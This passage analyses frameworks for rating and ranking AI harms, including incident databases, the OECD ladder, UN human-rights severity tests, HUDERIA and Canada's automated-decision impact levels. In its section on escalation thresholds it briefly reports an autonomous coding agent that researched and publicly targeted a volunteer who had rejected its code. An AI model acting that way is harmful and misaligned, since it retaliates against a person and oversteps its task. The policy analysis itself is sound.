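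Changes in the data may also reflect changes in reporting. People submit reports voluntarily, and more than 99 per cent of the reports in the database in 2023 were in English. If journalists lose interest in minor chatbot insults, the average recorded severity of toxic content will rise even if the content itself is no worse.

The MIT team also acknowledges that the tool misses harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers, because it rates incidents individually. The stereotyped images are another example, since a rater might reasonably call each one negligible and no later step adds them together.

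### The OECD's ladder

The OECD uses a few ranked terms instead of numbered levels. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, including their psychological health, or to critical infrastructure, human and legal rights, property, communities or the environment.

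A serious AI incident involves a death, serious harm to health, a serious violation of rights, serious harm to property, communities or the environment, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. This wording closely follows the European Union's definition of a serious incident. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope using its own resources.

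This scale separates near misses from harm more clearly than CSET's 2021 scale did. An event that could plausibly have led to harm is an AI hazard, or a serious hazard if the possible harm is serious. A car narrowly missing a pedestrian would be a serious hazard, and it would be a serious incident if the car killed her.

The steps cover wide ranges of harm. An incident with one death is serious, and so is one with 346 deaths, unless they overwhelm a community. The highest step depends on a community's ability to cope, so an accident that a large city could handle might be a disaster in a village. This is a sensible way to measure the need for outside help, but it can rank two identical death tolls differently. The definitions explicitly mention irreversibility only for infrastructure. Taken literally, that test would exclude a week-long blackout that ended with full repairs, though any death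 the blackout caused would still make it a serious incident.

Perset and Aranda also use the phrase "series of events" so that several small incidents can together amount to a serious one. They don't say how many incidents this takes or how similar they must be, and they leave each jurisdiction to judge seriousness. Their annex lists 11 dimensions of harm, including reversibility, as a starting point for a later reporting framework.

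### Harms that stay below the threshold

Governments need a threshold to decide which incidents deserve an urgent response. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested how well such thresholds work. They devised eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international coordination and applied them by hand to ten cases, with "escalate", "alert" and "discard" as the possible outcomes. One criterion, based on MIT's harm categories, was whether severity had reached level 4 or 5.

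The procedure worked well for events with a clear beginning and an identifiable role for AI, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. It worked less well for two cases of manipulation and psychological harm. In one, users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of people without their consent, peaking at about 6,700 an hour. In the other, OpenAI estimated that roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

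Neither case reached level 4 in any category. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining those scores. Gomez and her colleagues conclude that the existing severity descriptions do not fit distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity.

Both cases did end in "escalate", because another criterion let the assessors treat related incidents as one cluster. Gomez and colleagues say this raised the combined severity above the threshold, but don't explain how a cluster could reach level 4 when no single category did. The assessors presumably judged each cluster as a whole. A different team might have judged otherwise, and the paper concedes this about its method in general.

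The ChatGPT case also has no clear start or end. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition, a harm that continues at a low level across a large population. An alarm for such a harm would ring either constantly or never. They propose monitoring it as banks monitor fraud, by agreeing on a normal rate and reporting abnormal changes. This requires companies to measure the same thing, and they currently don't. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, while Anthropic has studied how conversations may disempower users. A high but stable level of harm could also come to seem acceptable.

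Loss of control is a different problem because the aim is to act before serious harm occurs. Gomez and colleagues therefore treat a developer's loss of control as an immediate reason to escalate, whatever harm has followed. They compare this with international health rules, which require countries to report any case of smallpox. In one of their test cases, an autonomous coding agent researched and publicly targeted a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The result was "alert". Such an event would rate low on a scale that measures only harm already done, even if it revealed a dangerous fault.

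The same content can also harm some victims more than others. Gomez and colleagues suggest adjusting severity for vulnerability, so that a chatbot that reinforces delusions would receive a higher rating if its user already had psychosis. The tracker's separate category for child sexual exploitation partly does this for children.

### Turning ordered grades into a ranking

None of these schemes explains how to rank whole types of harm. *AI Harmonics* offers a method that needs only an ordinal scale. An assessor orders groups of victims by how severe their harm is judged to be, from least to most, then works out how each type of harm is distributed across the groups.

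Suppose there are M groups, and the share of harm that falls on the group in position k is f_k. The paper draws a curve ℓ that starts at zero. For each group in turn, the curve moves right by that group's share and up by 1/M. The score is the area under the curve:

AIH = ∫₀¹ ℓ(x) dx, where ℓ passes through the points (f₁ + … + f_k, k/M) for k = 0, 1, …, M.

For example, the groups might be workers, users and the general public, in that order. If six of ten fraud records concern workers, three concern users and one concerns the general public, the three strips under the curve have areas of 0.6 × 1/6, 0.3 × 1/2 and 0.1 × 5/6, which add up to about 0.33. If two of ten election manipulation records concern workers, three concern users and five concern the general public, the areas add up to 0.60, so election manipulation gets the higher priority.

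Adding up the strips in general simplifies the score to (r − ½)/M, where r is the average position of the victims. The score is therefore a rescaled average rank. The average position is 1.5 for fraud and 2.3 for election manipulation, which gives the same results as before.

The score is an average, so it can't measure how concentrated harm is, although the paper describes it that way. A type of harm that falls entirely on the middle group scores 0.5, and so does one split evenly between the lowest and highest groups.

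The score also assumes equal distances between positions, although the paper presents freedom from such assumptions as an advantage. As with any average of ordinal ratings, using different numbers in the same order can therefore change which harm scores as worse.

The paper applies the method to 816 annotations from the AIAAIC Repository, using nine groups. From least to most severe, these are artists, subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government and the general public. The table shows each score, along with the lowest and highest scores that any order of the groups could produce.

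| Type of harm | Score | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Psychological | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Emotional and psychological | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Societal and cultural | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Reputational | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
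| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

*AI Harmonics* concludes that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention. But its score doesn't measure how badly anyone was hurt, because the severity value depends on the victim's group. "Subjects" include patients, students and immigrants whom a system targets and gives little control. If a hospital's software killed a patient, the death would be scored at position 2, while a false rumour about a minister would be scored at position 8.

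Political harm comes first largely because it tends to fall on governments and the general public, the two highest-ranked groups. Its score of 0.85 is almost the highest that any order could give it. Reversing the order would change each score to one minus its present value, so political harm would drop to 0.15 and come last, and financial harm would come first with 0.49.

The paper says that its order is only an illustration and that users can choose their own. It also reports that the ranking is robust, since one, two or five random swaps of neighbouring groups produced rankings that correlated with the original at 0.97 or more. These tests cover only small disagreements, though. Reversing the order of all nine groups takes 36 swaps of neighbours, so two assessors with opposed views about whose harm matters most would still get very different rankings.

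Another check, a comparison with the Criticality Index from research on cyber risk, adds no support for the paper's score. The paper treats the close match between the two measures as confirmation, but it also proves that each can be calculated from the other with a linear formula, so they were bound to match.

The data probably cover fewer incidents than the number of annotations suggests. The annotators worked between 14 March and 11 April 2024, while volunteers were testing Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy on 39 incidents. If these are the same annotations, the 816 records describe at most a few dozen incidents, with several people judging each one. The table also splits psychological harm into two categories whose detailed lists of harms largely overlap.

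### Ranking by count and ranking by severity

Harm to human rights and civil liberties has the highest counts in the annotations behind *AI Harmonics*, with 40 records for vulnerable groups and 39 for users, but it ties for sixth out of nine when the paper ranks harms by score. Harm to autonomy, which came first in Li and colleagues' count of generative AI incidents, ranks eighth by score.

Counts also differ between collections. Human rights ranked tenth of 12 in Li and colleagues' data, perhaps partly because they looked only at generative AI. A ranking of harms by frequency depends on which incidents reached the collection.

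In the 100 incidents CSET annotated in 2021, the most common types of harm were harm to social or political systems (19 incidents), psychological harm (18), physical harm (17) and harm to civil liberties (16). These counts are too close to set priorities, but eight of the incidents involved deaths, which is a strong reason to put physical harm first.

A pure severity score has the opposite problem of ignoring volume. If the worked example had 1,000 records of fraud instead of ten, in the same proportions, fraud would still score 0.33, and election manipulation, with ten records, would still rank higher. Yet 100 of the fraud records would concern the general public, compared with five of the election manipulation records.

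One practical compromise is to count only incidents at or above a chosen severity level, as the MIT tracker allows. A type of harm then rises in the ranking if its severe cases become more common, and trivial cases have no effect, however many there are. The result still depends heavily on the level chosen. A threshold of 4 would include a single incident that scored 4 but exclude the thousands of Grok images, each of which Gomez and colleagues thought might score only 2 or 3.

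## Human rights assessment: scale, scope and irremediability

Human rights assessment gives organisations a rule for choosing which harms to deal with first, including harms that have not happened yet. Incident databases grade harms after the event and mostly leave their users to rank them.

The rule comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). John Ruggie, the UN's special representative on business and human rights, spent six years developing the 31 principles, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them that June. They set a standard of conduct for companies of every size and industry but create no new obligations in international law. Under that standard, a company should avoid infringing people's human rights and address any harm to those rights in which it plays a part.

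### The severity test

Under Principle 14, the effort a company must make depends partly on how severe its impact on human rights is. The commentary on the principle lists three factors for judging severity: "scale, scope and irremediable character". A United Nations guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), defines them. Scale is the gravity of the impact, or severity in the narrow sense of how bad a harm is for each person. Scope is breadth, including people the harm will reach later, for example through slow-acting pollution. Irremediable character is irreversibility. The UN's "severity" covers all three, so it is a measure of magnitude.

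Money remedies a harm only to the extent that it can return victims to a position at least equivalent to their earlier one. An employer can repay underpaid staff with interest, but no payment can restore a lost hand. By the same test, the compensation Dutch parents now receive is only a partial remedy.

An impact can count as severe because of its scale, scope or irremediability alone. A single death can qualify by its gravity, and a milder harm by the number of people it reaches. This rule avoids a problem with adding scores, where a low score on one factor can offset a high score on another. However, it doesn't determine which of two severe impacts to address first. The UN guide notes that graver and more widespread harms are often harder to remedy, so a company that added separate scores for the three factors might count the same feature of a harm twice.

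Under the UN's scheme, how elaborate a company's safeguards should be depends more on the severity of its impacts than on its size. A firm with fewer than ten staff that trades minerals from a conflict zone, for example, needs safeguards that match that risk. Companies whose work risks severe impacts should also report formally on how they address them. A company that depends on a supplier that abuses people can wait less time for improvement when the abuse is more severe.

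Under Principle 24, companies should address all their impacts, but if they can't do so at once, they should begin with those that are most severe or that a delay would make irremediable. These can be different harms. Suppose a lender discovers that its software has overcharged 50,000 customers and wrongly refused loans to 20 families, whose home purchases will fall through on Friday. The lender can still refund the customers next month, but the families need an answer by Friday, even if the lender considers the overcharging more severe overall.

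The commentary adds that severity is relative to the other impacts a company has identified. It gives no fixed anchors like the death tolls and financial losses on the MIT tracker's scale. The advantage is that a company can't ignore all its harms as too minor, because some will always rank as its most severe. But an outsider can't use the test to compare two companies, since one firm's most severe impact might be trivial beside another's.

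### Why likelihood counts for less

Ordinary risk management combines the consequences of an event with its probability. The United Nations guide makes severity "the predominant factor" for human rights, and says that probability may help to rank potential impacts in some circumstances. One reason is that the company and its victims bear different risks. A company assessing risks to itself can accept a small chance of a large loss because it benefits in the years when nothing goes wrong, but the people it harms don't share that benefit. Similarly, the guide states that human rights have no equivalent of a carbon offset, so a benefit in one area can't cancel a failure in another.

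The two approaches can set different priorities. Suppose a company sells software to police forces and finds two faults. One has a 1 per cent chance this year of putting 50 innocent people in jail, an expected 0.5 victims. The other will certainly send 100 people parking fines that they don't owe. An assessor who multiplied severity by probability would put the fines first unless they judged a wrongful jailing to be more than 200 times worse than a wrongful fine. An assessor who put severity first would deal with the jailings first, without having to estimate that ratio.

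Ranking harms strictly by severity would put a one-in-a-billion disaster ahead of a serious injury that will probably happen next month. The UN's definition of a human rights risk has no minimum probability. In practice, a company has to decide which harms are credible enough to put on its list, so it still judges likelihood, and outsiders may not see that judgment. If the company disclosed which harms it had dismissed as too unlikely, others could at least question the decision.

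Probability doesn't matter for harms that have already happened. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that has caused or contributed to such a harm has to provide a remedy or cooperate in one.

### Generative AI and the B-Tech project

The UN human rights office applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies through its B-Tech project. In 2023 the project published a taxonomy of human rights risks from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The taxonomy groups risks by the right at stake, such as privacy or freedom of expression, so it too sorts harms by kind. But the Guiding Principles already give its users a rule for deciding which harms to address first.

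Severity depends on the impact on people, not on the category of harm. A chatbot that reveals a user's shopping habits and one that reveals a political activist's address to her government both interfere with privacy. The second harm is graver because the activist may face prison, and it may also be impossible to remedy.

Severity determines when a company should respond to a harm, but what it should do also depends on its part in causing the harm. The United Nations distinguishes between companies that cause a harm, those that contribute to it, and those linked to it only through a business relationship. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop doing so and help repair the damage. A company that is only linked to the harm should use its influence over whoever is responsible, but it doesn't have to provide the remedy itself.

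This distinction matters for AI because several companies often stand between a model and the people it harms. Suppose an employer uses a recruitment tool that another firm built on a third firm's language model, and the tool rejects applicants because of their ethnicity. The harm is equally severe whichever company is at fault, but the three companies may owe the applicants different things. A developer could easily misuse the distinction by blaming its customers for every harm, including those caused by how it trained the model.

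### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, developed HUDERIA specifically for AI. Organisations use it to judge how a system could harm people's rights, weaken democracy or undermine the rule of law. The *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) sets out the method, which builds on a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Both companies and public bodies can use it, so it would suit a tax authority, unlike the UN's corporate standard.

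The first of the method's four elements is a context-based risk analysis, known as COBRA. A team describes the system and the people it may affect, looks for risk factors in the system's purpose, its design and how its operators will use it, and maps possible harms to rights, democracy and the rule of law. In the final step, triage, the team decides whether the system needs further assessment. At this stage it also considers "zero questions", such as whether an existing process would solve the problem better than AI.

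The second element is stakeholder engagement, in which the team may consult the people the system could harm. The third is a detailed assessment of each possible harm, and the fourth is a mitigation plan. In order of preference, the team plans to avoid the harm, reduce it, restore its victims to their earlier position, or compensate them if nothing else is possible or effective. The team repeats the review as the system or its surroundings change, until the system goes out of use.

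The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) keeps the same four variables as the 2024 version and adds supporting materials for COBRA. Scale, as in the UN principles, means the seriousness of a harm, and the team asks whether some people would suffer it more acutely than others. Scope covers the number of people affected, how long the effects last, and exposure, which is the proportion of a group that the system harms. If a system wrongly cuts off 900 members of a minority of 1,000 and 900 members of a majority of a million, exposure is 90 per cent for the minority and 0.09 per cent for the majority.

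The team judges reversibility by considering how much effort recovery would take. A family with savings might get through three months without a benefit payment, while a poorer one might lose its home, so the same error could be reversible for the first family but not the second. The team estimates probability from data, expert judgment and knowledge of the context.

Placing duration under scope blurs the difference between breadth and permanence. A harm to ten people that lasts for decades could score higher on scope than a harm to 100 people that lasts a week. The supporting materials also use "scale" in its everyday sense, to describe whether a system will affect local, national or global populations. A team might therefore mistakenly record a system's reach as the gravity of its effects.

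The materials give examples of systems that affect different numbers of people, which help teams judge breadth consistently. A local charity's chatbot for survivors of domestic violence is small, a job-application filter that handles about 10,000 people a year is moderate, a health insurer's prediction system with 1.2 million policyholders is large, and an identity platform covering more than 50 million people is very large. But size alone doesn't determine priority, since a wrong answer about a shelter from the charity's chatbot could put a woman's life in danger.

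The examples for time are less convincing. The short-term example is a municipal chatbot that answers tenants' questions about rent arrears and eviction notices. A conversation is brief, but if the chatbot gave a tenant the wrong deadline for challenging an eviction, the consequences could last for years.

HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining its variables. An organisation can use a numerical score, a matrix or a set of rules. The method suggests considering both grave harms to few people and slight harms to many and, for democracy and the rule of law, widespread and long-lasting effects. The lack of a fixed formula makes the method easier to fit into different legal systems and existing procedures, but two careful teams could agree on every variable for a system and still disagree about whether to build it.

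The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method isn't binding. Countries that join the Council's treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, may use or adapt the method, but the Council doesn't treat it as a means of implementing the treaty. By contrast, Canada's rules for automated government decisions attach legal requirements to levels of impact and reversibility, and European Union law uses severity and probability to set duties.

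There is little published evidence on how HUDERIA performs. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment* (2025), the Council opened a HUDERIA Academy and Platform in June 2025 to help put the method into practice. The Council of Europe's *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025) reports that its AI committee adopted the COBRA materials that November. These steps support the method's use but do not test whether its assessments are accurate or reduce harm. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, an overview of the method, presents no completed assessment. A good test would compare several independent teams' ratings of the same system, as researchers have done with severity ratings in incident databases.

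### The three test harms

A team applying HUDERIA to the Dutch childcare benefit model before its launch would have found several of the risk factors in the 2026 materials: a system that informs decisions about welfare, people in a weak economic position, and a risk of repeating existing discrimination. The Council of Europe also uses poorer people's exposure to a model that allocates public benefits as an example. The harm would rate high for both scale and scope, and the families with the least money would have the hardest time recovering. The team would almost certainly have gone on to a full assessment, and might have stopped the project when it asked whether the model was compatible with human rights.

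The case also shows why delay matters. If officials had restored a family's payments after one month, the family might have caught up with its rent. Once it had lost its home, the same payment could no longer put it back where it was. Under a rule like Principle 24, the tax authority would have had to help the families closest to eviction first. HUDERIA also mentions the effect of delay, but it has teams set the order by comparing probability and severity, so the role of urgency is less clearly defined.

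Stereotyped images are a harder case because each picture does little harm. But HUDERIA's questions about scope also cover cumulative effects, including whether a system reinforces long-standing disadvantages or adds to the effects of similar systems. Answering them would lead a team to ask whether girls who keep seeing only male surgeons will be less likely to consider becoming surgeons. The materials also include questions specifically about children, because harm to them can be disproportionate and long-lasting. This approach is better than rating each incident separately, but the team would still need evidence of how much the images influence people's choices.

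The two approaches differ most clearly on loss of control over an AI system. Loss of control would rank first for severity under the Guiding Principles, and uncertainty about its probability would do little to lower that rank unless the company judged it not credible and left it off the list.

Under HUDERIA, a team may end the process at triage if the harms it has identified are "insignificant or unlikely". A team that thought loss of control unlikely could therefore stop before the detailed assessment, however severe the harm would be. The method also links a harm's probability to the quality and quantity of information suggesting it will happen. There is little such information about unprecedented events, and a careless assessor might treat the lack of evidence as evidence of safety. The materials do include relevant questions about high levels of autonomy, unpredictable behaviour and people's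 ability to override a system. An organisation could fix the problem by requiring the full assessment for any system whose worst credible harm is both extreme and irreversible.

| | A: stereotyped images | B: Dutch childcare benefit | C: loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order under Principle 24, if one organisation faced all three | Probably third, despite very wide scope | Second, or first where delay would cost families their homes | First, if the organisation considers it credible |
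| HUDERIA triage | Depends on the weight the team gives to slight harms that add up | Full assessment | Full assessment, unless the team dismisses it as unlikely |
| Useful forms of mitigation | Avoid or reduce | Avoid or reduce beforehand; now restore and compensate | Avoid or reduce beforehand only |

The Guiding Principles apply to companies, so the second column is an analogy for how the Dutch state might have used the same rule.

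### Ranking harms without ranking rights

Lawyers and campaigners may object that ranking harms by severity conflicts with the idea of human rights. The United Nations guide describes rights as "interrelated, interdependent and indivisible". If a company deals with threats to life before threats to free expression, it seems to treat expression as a lesser right. Governments and companies have always had reasons to call some rights less urgent, and a formal ranking could also give them a respectable excuse.

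Principle 24 ranks responses to particular harms, and it applies only when a company can't address all its harms at once. The company must still address the harms ranked lowest. No right has a permanent place in the ranking. A state that jails thousands of journalists harms free expression far more gravely than a clinic harms the right to health by losing one patient's appointment, so expression would come first in that comparison. Companies should also review all human rights from time to time, because a right that faces little risk today may face more after a new product or a change of government.

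The UN guide singles out "gross" abuses, such as genocide, slavery and torture. Under Principle 23, companies should treat the risk of involvement in them as a matter of legal compliance. Violations of economic, social and cultural rights can also be gross if they are grave and systematic, for example if they happen on a large scale. Whether an abuse is gross therefore depends mostly on what happens to people, as severity does, rather than on which right is violated.

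The reply is convincing in principle, but weaker when money runs out. If a company fixes five harms a year and finds five new, more severe ones every year, it will never fix the sixth harm on its first list. Its order of response then becomes a ranking of whose rights it protects. Deadlines or a share of the budget reserved for less severe harms could prevent this, but a stated order can't. Victims of stereotyped images have the most to gain from such a reserve, because harms like theirs would almost always rank as less severe in a direct comparison.

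The definitions also don't settle how to compare gravity across rights. An assessor has to decide, for example, whether a month in detention is worse than losing a livelihood, and reasonable people disagree. Calling this a comparison of impacts doesn't make the decision easier, but it makes the assessor look at what happened to the people involved.

The objection applies more strongly to HUDERIA than to the Guiding Principles. At triage, a team considers whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks, including its effects on human rights. The team separately asks whether the system is incompatible with those rights, and the method prioritizes avoiding harm over compensating for it. Still, a welfare ministry could conclude that faster payments for a million families justified wrongly accusing a few thousand. The UN's rule against offsets bars companies from reasoning this way, and a public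 body using HUDERIA would be wise to adopt the same rule.

### Who does the judging

Under the United Nations principles, the company judges how severe its own harms are. It should draw on human rights expertise and consult the people it may harm directly, taking account of barriers such as language. If it can't consult them, it should consult credible independent experts, including human rights defenders. Complaints procedures also help, since patterns in the complaints can reveal harms the company missed. But the company still makes the final decision, and it may lose money if it admits that a harm is severe.

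HUDERIA encourages team members to consider how their background, education and institution might limit their view of the people a system affects, and whose perspective is missing. However, consultation is optional, and the team decides on its form after COBRA. If the team wrongly concludes at triage that a harm is minor, it may never speak to the people who could have corrected it. The materials to help teams choose whom to consult, and how, were still unfinished when the Council published the 2026 edition.

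The Dutch case supports consulting affected people earlier. Parents could have explained what would happen to them if the payments stopped, and some could have explained how hard it was to prove their innocence when officials didn't say which papers were missing. The tax authority could have learned a lot about gravity and reversibility by asking parents how many weeks they could pay the rent without the benefit.

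Others can judge some aspects of a harm better than the people who suffer it. A parent knows how losing a payment affected her family, but not how many other families had the same experience. A girl may not notice that she has seen a thousand pictures of male surgeons, or know whether they affected her choice of career. Researchers can estimate such effects by comparing groups. Nearly everyone could be a victim of a loss of control over AI, and nobody has lived through one, so consultation can show how much risk people would accept but not how large the risk is.

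A sensible division would give affected people the main say on how grave a harm is and what would count as a remedy, and leave estimates of breadth and probability mostly to specialists. Where the two groups disagree, the assessment should record both ratings instead of averaging them, because an average would hide the fact that the people who would bear the harm consider it worse than the people building the system do.

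## Canada's automated-decision rules: impact levels set by reversibility

Canada's federal government grades an automated system before officials use it, and the grade determines which safeguards the department must adopt. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. The directive covers any technology, including simple rule-based software and machine learning, that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. An administrative decision is one made under legal powers that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives examples that include deciding who receives a benefit, who may enter Canada and whether to investigate someone's conduct.

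The impact level comes from the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that officials complete when they begin designing a system and again before they launch it. They must publish the final result and revise it if the system's functions or scope change.

### The four levels

The 2023 edition of the directive describes each level by how long the effects of a decision last and whether anyone can reverse them.

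| Level | Impact | Typical effects | Share of maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | Reversible and brief | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | 26–50% |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% |

The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the latest amendments to 24 June 2025. The Secretariat's 2024 draft of them, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, keeps almost the same wording for effects. It lists the same interests at every level: the rights of individuals or communities; people's equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; health or well-being; economic interests; and the sustainability of an ecosystem. It also adds to each level the context in which the system operates and the risk from its data. The current questionnaire page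 describes the levels similarly but cites some different section numbers, so the final directive doesn't match the draft exactly.

These definitions treat severity, duration and irreversibility as rising together, but they often don't. A system that wrongly stops a poor family's income for a week does grave but brief harm, so it doesn't fit neatly into any level. Neither does a system that permanently deletes an unimportant file by mistake. The definitions also leave out breadth, although the Secretariat suggests reviewing an assessment more often if the system affects many people.

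### From answers to a level

According to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, officials answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and the points scored add up to the raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation: consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

If the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of its maximum, which takes 62 points, officials deduct 15 per cent from the raw score. Otherwise they deduct nothing. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines the impact level.

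The table applies this to a system like the Dutch childcare benefit model. The maximum scores come from the Secretariat, but the system's scores are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | Benefit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, including whom it serves | 10 | 22 | 15 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
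| Impact | 20 | 52 | 36 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 25 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 98 |

The model scores 98 of 169 points, or 58 per cent, which puts it at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score would fall to 83.3, or 49 per cent, and it would drop to Level II. The same number of mitigation points would move any system with a raw score between 87 and 99 from Level III to Level II.

A department with the Dutch authority's record on appeals and explanations shouldn't earn the deduction. But officials first complete the questionnaire at the design stage, when they may have to answer from plans alone, so a department could honestly describe a good appeals process and then fail to build it. The second assessment, before launch, should catch this if officials answer it carefully.

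### What each level triggers

The draft amendments set out these duties for each level.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to clients | Plain-language notice | Same | Notice that also directs clients to a published explanation | Same as III |
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | Also an individual explanation after a refusal or regulatory action | Same as II | Same as II |
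| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects on different population groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Human involvement | System may decide; staff check quality and can override it | Same | A human must make the final decision | Same as III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

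The directive's 2023 edition required no notice or approval at Level I, and no approval at Level II. It also let departments replace expert review with an article in a peer-reviewed journal. The Secretariat proposed removing that option because a journal's reviewers were unlikely to examine the ethical and technical questions as broadly as the directive intended.

The main effect of the benefit model's drop from Level III to Level II would be that the system could refuse payments without an official deciding each case. But a human decision is a limited safeguard, as the manual checks in the Dutch case showed. The duty to give each refused client the main reasons might have helped the parents more, because they would have known what to contest. It applies from Level II upwards, so the deduction wouldn't remove it.

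Peer review could also expose a fault before launch. The draft extends it from the system to the assessment, so an expert could challenge the answers that produced the impact level. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* advises departments to include affected groups in consultations on the review where possible. However, Level I systems need no review, so nobody outside the department has to check whether a system was wrongly scored at that level.

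### How a total can hide an irreversible effect

The rules define Level IV decisions as having irreversible and perpetual effects. But a system reaches Level IV by scoring at least 76 per cent of the points, and most points have nothing to do with reversibility.

The impact area is worth 52 points, or 31 per cent of the total, slightly less than the data area. Reversibility and duration share those 52 points with rights, equality, dignity, privacy, health, economic interests, the environment and how well the system works for different groups. An impact question is worth at most 2.6 points on average, about 1.5 per cent of the total. If the benefit model's 98 points assume reversible and brief effects, and changing those answers to irreversible and perpetual added six points, its score would rise from 58 to 62 per cent and it would stay at Level III.

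A system with the maximum score for impact and zero everywhere else would get 31 per cent, which is Level II. One with zero for impact and the maximum everywhere else would get 69 per cent, which is Level III. No real system would score like this, but less extreme scores can also put a lower-impact system at a higher level.

A simple, hypothetical rule-based tool checks whether asylum seekers filed their papers on time. If it misreads a date, Canada may deport a woman to a country where the police kill her. A second hypothetical system uses machine learning to sort passport renewals into a queue, drawing on photographs, travel records and written notes. If it makes a mistake, a passport arrives a week late.

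| Risk area | Maximum | Asylum deadline tool | Passport queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 10 | 15 |
| System | 17 | 4 | 13 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 2 | 13 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Impact | 52 | 45 | 12 |
| Data | 55 | 8 | 45 |
| Total | 169 | 77 | 101 |
| Share and level | | 46%, Level II | 60%, Level III |

Unlike the passport queue, the asylum tool could reject people without a human making the final decision. Its effect fits the definition of Level IV, but its simple design and small amount of data lower it to Level II.

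The Secretariat has a partial defence, because the raw score is meant to measure the risks of automating a decision, not only the harm a wrong decision does. An opaque algorithm and messy data make errors more likely, so scoring them roughly accounts for likelihood. A score based on 65 answers is also harder to manipulate than a single answer. If the reversibility answer alone set the level, officials could avoid needing the Treasury Board's approval by choosing "difficult to reverse" instead of "irreversible".

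A floor would keep most of these advantages. Officials would still add up the points, but a system with irreversible effects on someone's life, health or basic rights could not fall below Level III, however simple it was. The United Nations' human rights test is similar in that irremediable harm alone can make an impact severe. The floor would depend on officials' own answer about reversibility, so an outside reviewer would need to check that answer for low-scoring systems too.

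Under Canada's rules, officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. A department that hasn't found out whether people can recover from a wrong decision will score lower than one that has found out that they can't. A more cautious rule would give unknown answers the highest score, at least for reversibility, which would give departments a reason to find out.

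The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has revised its definitions of the impact levels to match the scoring more closely. In an earlier edition of the tool's page, it wrote that levels were "distinguished based on criteria of reversibility and expected duration". The current page treats these as two factors alongside context and data. According to the fourth review, the new definitions were meant to reflect the questionnaire's areas more accurately. The change makes the levels less misleading, but a reader who sees "Level II" on a published assessment still can't tell whether the harm is reversible without reading the individual answers.

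The same review proposed banning some uses. Departments would not be allowed, for example, to act against someone based solely on a predicted probability of crime, or to use emotion recognition to judge a person's risk or skills without human oversight. Low scores elsewhere can't offset a ban, so this approach avoids the problem with adding points. The list of bans would be in a separate directive and would cover only uses that officials had thought of in advance.

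### Scores in practice

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that manages work on Employment Insurance claims shows how a benefits system can score low. Employment Insurance supports people who have lost their jobs. The system had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, and received no deduction. It was rated Level I, so the department did not have to arrange peer review, give notice or analyze effects on different groups.

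A low impact level is reasonable if the system only changes the order in which staff handle files. But the department prioritised active claims, and officers would recalculate a claim if the client asked about it. Without notice, some clients may not have known to ask. The draft amendments would fix this by requiring notice at every level.

Scores from different years are hard to compare because the questionnaire changes. It had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions at the time of the 2024 review, and now has 65 and 41. World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, traced changes to the questions, requirements and scoring, and reported that the team in charge calls the tool a work in progress. Regular revision is useful, but a system's impact level may drop after a revision even if the department has changed nothing about the system.

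Departments have also struggled to know how much work satisfies a requirement. A witness who had worked on the directive told parliamentarians that departments looked for acceptable standards and that nobody had developed any (openparliament.ca). Two departments at Level II could therefore commission very different peer reviews and both claim to comply.

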